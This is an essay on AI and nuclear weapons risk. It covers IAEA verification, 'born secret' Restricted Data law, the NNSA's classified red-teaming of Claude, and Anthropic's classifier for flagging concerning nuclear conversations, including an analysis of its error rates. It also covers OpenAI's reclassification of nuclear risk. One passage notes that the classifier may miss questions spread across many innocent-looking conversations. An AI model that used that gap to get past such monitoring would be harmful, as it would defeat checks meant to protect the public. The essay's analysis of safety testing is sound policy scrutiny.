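Satellite images have a similar problem, and a state may also try to disguise what it builds. Allison and Herzog see early promise in combining AI with heat-sensing satellites, but say that deliberate concealment still makes fully automatic detection hard. Korda (2026) recalls in *Eyes in the Sky* that open-source researchers outside government used commercial satellite images to discover 320 new missile silos in China in 2021. Silos are large, and China was already a nuclear power, so this doesn't show that outsiders would spot a small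 hidden enrichment plant. Yanliang Pan examines what machine learning adds to open-source intelligence (OSINT), the analysis of publicly available information, in *Next-Generation OSINT*, an article on the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *AI* page. Allison and Herzog count Pan among the optimists, citing an article Pan wrote with Cheng on how language models can reduce the risks from weapons of mass destruction.

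The IAEA expects AI to help both inspectors and states seeking nuclear weapons. Its *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, the report of a January 2025 workshop, says AI already saves time in reviewing camera footage and sorting open-source information. It also warns that AI may be used in making nuclear material, including in enrichment. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) announced SGAi, an initiative to find and deploy uses of AI in safeguards, and listed AI among the technologies that could help states get nuclear weapons.

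The same document supports Allison and Herzog's worry about slow institutions. The IAEA's regular budget pays for inspections, but new capabilities depend heavily on voluntary contributions, and the agency's workload is growing. It also needs tools that run on a secure network cut off from the internet, so inspectors can't send sensitive files to a commercial chatbot. Detection will probably advance faster than the model's two small steps suggest, but it is likely to lag behind the commercial AI models it builds on.

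### Findings that inspectors cannot explain

Inspectors who suspect a state of cheating need evidence that other governments will believe and that the accused state can answer. Many AI systems can flag a shipment or building as suspicious without giving a reason a person can check. The accused state could dismiss such a finding as a software error, and the inspectors might not be able to prove otherwise. They would also have trouble ruling out an error themselves, since the workshop report describes plausible but false answers as an unavoidable feature of current generative AI.

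The IAEA has responded by keeping people in charge of the findings. The workshop report says that AI cannot replace analysts and inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions. It suggests smaller, more transparent models for some tasks, and systems that cite the source documents for their answers. Even an unexplained alert can be useful if it directs inspectors to the right place and the state lets them in, because the samples and records they collect there can serve as evidence independent of the alert.

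In Iran, the IAEA has lacked the access it needs to verify nuclear material. In January 2026 the IAEA (2026) told Iran that without declarations, reports on the affected facilities and access to check them, it could not conclude that declared material had stayed in peaceful use. Iran replied that acts of aggression and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable. According to the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, in Anadolu Agency's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu*, by September inspectors had done no verification on the ground for more than six months, apart from one visit to the Bushehr power plant in June. Better image analysis could help the IAEA watch Iran's sites from above, but it can't measure how much uranium is inside a closed container.

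## What companies and the US government have tested, and what secrecy hides

To find out whether an AI model can help someone build a nuclear weapon, testers have to know whether its answers are correct, but US law keeps many of the correct answers secret. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 calls this information Restricted Data. The category covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has declassified or otherwise removed from the category.

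Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, because it is defined by its subject matter. Lawyers call it "born secret", although the phrase isn't in the Act. On this reading, a physicist who worked out a weapon design at home would hold a government secret without ever having seen a classified document.

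### Secrets that outsiders worked out

In 1976, John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate supervised by the physicist Freeman Dyson, used public sources to design a plutonium bomb for a physics paper. Nobody built the device, and the paper is weaker evidence than the Nth Country Experiment because weapons designers assessed that experiment's result. But Phillips's paper showed that a student could produce something the government might regard as Restricted Data.

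The courts came close to settling the matter in 1979, when the government sued *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, under the Atomic Energy Act to stop it from publishing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had pieced it together from public material and interviews. Judge Robert Warren blocked publication. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, because it takes a large industry and skilled scientists, but he thought the article might help a medium-sized country build one faster. Many nuclear specialists now make a similar argument about uplift from AI.

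The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper printed a letter from another amateur researcher containing similar information. The magazine then published Morland's article. No higher court ruled on whether the government can treat a citizen's own work as a secret. The government has continued to claim that power, and in 2001 the Energy Department classified parts of a laser enrichment process that a private Australian company had developed.

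### When a model writes the answer

The Act's definition of Restricted Data doesn't depend on who or what produces the data, so a correct, detailed weapon design would seem to qualify even if a chatbot wrote it. The Act's criminal provisions on disclosure are narrower, applying to people who pass on Restricted Data intending to harm the United States or help a foreign nation, or with reason to believe that someone will use it that way. A company could argue that it didn't know what its model would write, though that argument would be weaker once officials had warned the company. No court appears to have considered how these provisions apply to AI.

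Companies that test their models have trouble grading the answers. Employees without security clearances can't see the government's answer key, and an accurate one they wrote themselves might also be Restricted Data. Specialists with clearances know more but can't freely share it. When such information appears in public, the Energy Department has a "no comment" policy, because confirming a correct guess would reveal the secret. A company can therefore test its model on unclassified material, which leaves out much of what matters, or give the government access to the model.

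### What Washington asked for

In an executive order of October 2023, President Biden told the Energy Department to develop ways to test whether AI output could create threats, including nuclear, chemical and biological ones. He also required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

A national security memorandum of October 2024 required the NNSA, part of the Energy Department, to develop rapid tests of whether AI models could create or worsen nuclear and radiological dangers, including tests that used Restricted Data. Those tests require computers cleared to hold such data. The NNSA (2026) has since set up a cloud environment for Secret Restricted Data with Amazon Web Services, which it describes as a milestone in its digital modernisation.

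The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a Commerce Department centre to head government evaluations of leading models for national security risks, which still included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as cyberattacks. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, set up classified assessments, but these cover cyber capabilities. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), participating developers would let the government examine the most capable models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. None of these documents required models to pass an evaluation of nuclear risks before release.

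The Federation of American Scientists objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the cyber standards and decides which models meet them, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors. Testing AI models for nuclear risks has a similar problem, but independent assessors would be harder to find because many of the people qualified to check the NNSA's judgement work at laboratories it funds.

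### Inside the classified tests

The best-known nuclear tests of a commercial model began in April 2024, when the NNSA started red-teaming Anthropic's Claude. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported that the pilot began with Claude 3 Sonnet, moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and was due to run until February 2025. Anthropic believed it was the first time anyone had used a leading commercial model in a top secret environment. In that setting, testers could draw on knowledge that Anthropic's staff lacked to ask questions and judge the answers.

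Anthropic did not disclose the findings, citing the sensitivity of the tests. The public doesn't know whether Claude gave dangerous answers, whether the testers compared it with a search engine, or how they would have defined a failure. Anthropic and the NNSA later built protections together, but they might have done this as a precaution even if the tests found nothing alarming.

The protection they announced in August 2025 is a classifier, an AI system that sorts content into categories, much as a spam filter sorts email. According to Anthropic, after a year of red-teaming, the NNSA drew up a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with Anthropic, whose staff turned it into a classifier.

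They then had to check that the classifier worked. The NNSA couldn't share secrets, and Anthropic didn't want to share its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore used examples from the NNSA to generate artificial prompts, ran them through the classifier and sent back the results. The NNSA checked whether the scores matched the correct labels, and Anthropic adjusted the classifier and repeated the process. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, there were more than 300 prompts.

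### What the 96 per cent figure means

Anthropic reported that the classifier detected 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones by mistake, and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. These figures reveal the mix of prompts. Since every error was a missed concerning prompt, the overall error rate of 3.8 per cent must equal the 5.2 per cent miss rate multiplied by the share of prompts that were concerning:

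0.038 = 0.052 × share concerning

About 73 per cent of the prompts were therefore concerning. If there were exactly 300 prompts, about 219 were concerning and 81 were harmless, and the classifier missed about 11 of the concerning ones.

The test's 81 harmless prompts are too few to show that the classifier never raises false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7 per cent of harmless conversations would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of flagging none of the 81. So even if the artificial prompts were perfectly typical of real ones, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from zero to about 3.7 per cent. In real use, unlike in the test, harmless conversations vastly outnumber concerning ones. At a rate of 3.7 per cent, a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects would produce 37,000 false alarms.

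The classifier did raise false alarms once it was running on real conversations. Events in the Middle East had led more people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. Anthropic takes this as evidence for combining tools, which seems reasonable, but the false alarms also show that the artificial prompts were easier to classify than real conversations.

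The evidence that the classifier catches real misuse is weaker. Anthropic's example is that the classifier flagged deliberately concerning prompts from the company's own red-teamers, who didn't know about it. This is a fair blind test of obvious cases, but it is less informative about whether the classifier would catch someone who spreads questions over many innocent-looking conversations. The classifier also covered only part of Claude's traffic when Anthropic described it, so the 94.8 per cent figure applies only to the conversations it examined.

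More importantly for the debate about proliferation, the test measured how well the classifier recognises conversations, so even a perfect score would not show whether Claude's answers would have helped people asking about weapons. The undisclosed red-teaming results might provide more evidence about this uplift.

### Can a model reveal what it never learned?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety. She calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a bomb "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it can't reveal any and the classifier is pointless.

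Her argument is a reason for caution about the red-teaming results. If the testers found nothing dangerous, the model might have known too little, and the result would then be no evidence of how well its protections worked. A clean result would also be weak evidence about later models, and the two models publicly named in the tests both date from 2024.

But an AI model might help someone design a weapon even if its training data contains no secrets. Phillips, Morland and the Nth Country physicists all worked without access to secrets. Newer models can also go beyond what they have read. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that these models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. Still, reasoning alone can't replace all the secret test data that weapons designers rely on, so Khlaaf's objection is stronger for a finished, reliable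 weapon than for the early stages of a design.

Anthropic justified the classifier partly by arguing that companies need to keep watch as models become more capable. If models continue to improve at weapons-relevant science, that answers the charge that the tool is useless, but it doesn't show that today's Claude is dangerous without the classifier.

### A partnership caught in a political dispute

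In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, with six months to phase it out. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 4 March (Arms Control Today, *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026).

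US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said relations had improved by September, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Back in Trump’s Favour, Says US Commerce Chief* (2026), although the court fight over the Pentagon's designation continued. Neither the NNSA nor Anthropic appears to have said publicly whether the nuclear work survived the review. The arrangement was voluntary, so an unrelated dispute could end it. Anthropic could keep running the classifier without the government, but it would have more trouble updating the list of warning signs or finding out whether a new model's answers contained Restricted Data.

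### How OpenAI reclassified nuclear risk

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, in December 2023. The framework tracked chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together as one of its main risk categories, with risk levels from low to critical.

OpenAI tested its o1 model against that scale in 2024. According to the system card, the safety document published with the model, OpenAI recruited nine specialists in radiological and nuclear subjects from government and industry. They questioned a version of o1 that OpenAI had not trained to refuse harmful requests, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the model could answer. OpenAI concluded that o1 could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon. It added that it had used no classified information or Restricted Data, which limited what it could test.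 The exercise was red-teaming and didn't measure uplift.

In April 2025 OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a new set of "research categories". To remain a tracked category, a risk had to meet five criteria:

- AI could plausibly lead to the harm.
- Testers can measure the relevant capabilities.
- The harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
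- Nobody could cause it in the same way, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- The harm would be immediate or impossible to undo.

OpenAI did not go through the criteria one by one for nuclear weapons, though a nuclear explosion obviously meets the third and fifth. Its explanation was partly the familiar one that a weapon requires fissile material, specialised equipment and expertise, which bears on whether AI could plausibly make the difference. It also said that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, which makes the risk hard to measure.

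The change matters because OpenAI measures tracked capabilities before each major release and has set levels at which it must add protections, but does neither for research categories. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse dangerous nuclear requests and checks that they do. But if the main obstacle was measuring the risk, the regular nuclear tests ended partly because of secrecy, not because anyone had shown the risk to be small.

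OpenAI also decided to prioritize nuclear research over radiological research because a nuclear attack would be far more severe. That ranking of harms is sensible, but the measured evidence favors putting radiological research first. Gupta and colleagues found confirmed uplift from the model on radiological plans but not on the nuclear smuggling exercise. Companies can also study dirty bombs with less government help, because the weapon involves fewer secrets.

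In 2026 OpenAI again named all four kinds of CBRN weapon in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules. The framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. This is far below the threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's own policy, and evacuation and clean-up alone could plausibly cost $1 billion after a dirty bomb in a business district. However, the upper two of the framework's three CBRN risk tiers describe only biological and chemical threats. For nuclear and radiological weapons, OpenAI repeats that it will continue its research and consult national security officials.

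### What the latest system cards cover

Anthropic's published assessments have also narrowed. An earlier version of its scaling policy, the equivalent of OpenAI's framework, set capability thresholds for all CBRN weapons. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, the weapons thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons, and the contents list no nuclear or radiological evaluation.

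In the biological tests in the same document, experts tried to develop attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (no better than textbooks or a simple search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median was 2, meaning that the model saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. No expert gave it a 4. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published comparable scores for nuclear weapons.

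One part of Anthropic's assessment could in principle cover a state's nuclear programme. In it, Anthropic considers whether a model could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams, and names weapons development as one of the fields where this would be dangerous. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not, but its reasons concerned AI research. The model had not doubled the pace of the company's own progress and was not close to replacing its scientists and engineers. A model that falls short of that standard might still greatly help a government that lacks a few nuclear engineers.

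Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on their system card, has headings for biological threats, autonomy and cybersecurity, but none for nuclear weapons. OpenAI (2026) reported its first "Critical" rating, in cybersecurity, for GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September. A model can't receive a nuclear rating under the April 2025 framework, because only tracked categories have levels and nuclear isn't one of them.

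The lack of public nuclear results could mean that companies think obtaining nuclear material is the real barrier, that they can't run a meaningful test, or that the government has run one and classified the outcome. Outsiders can't tell which, and each explanation would call for a different response. After a conference of more than 100 experts in April 2026, Berke, Herzog and colleagues wrote *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*. It asks developers to assess emerging capabilities before release but doesn't specify how anyone without a security clearance could check a nuclear assessment.
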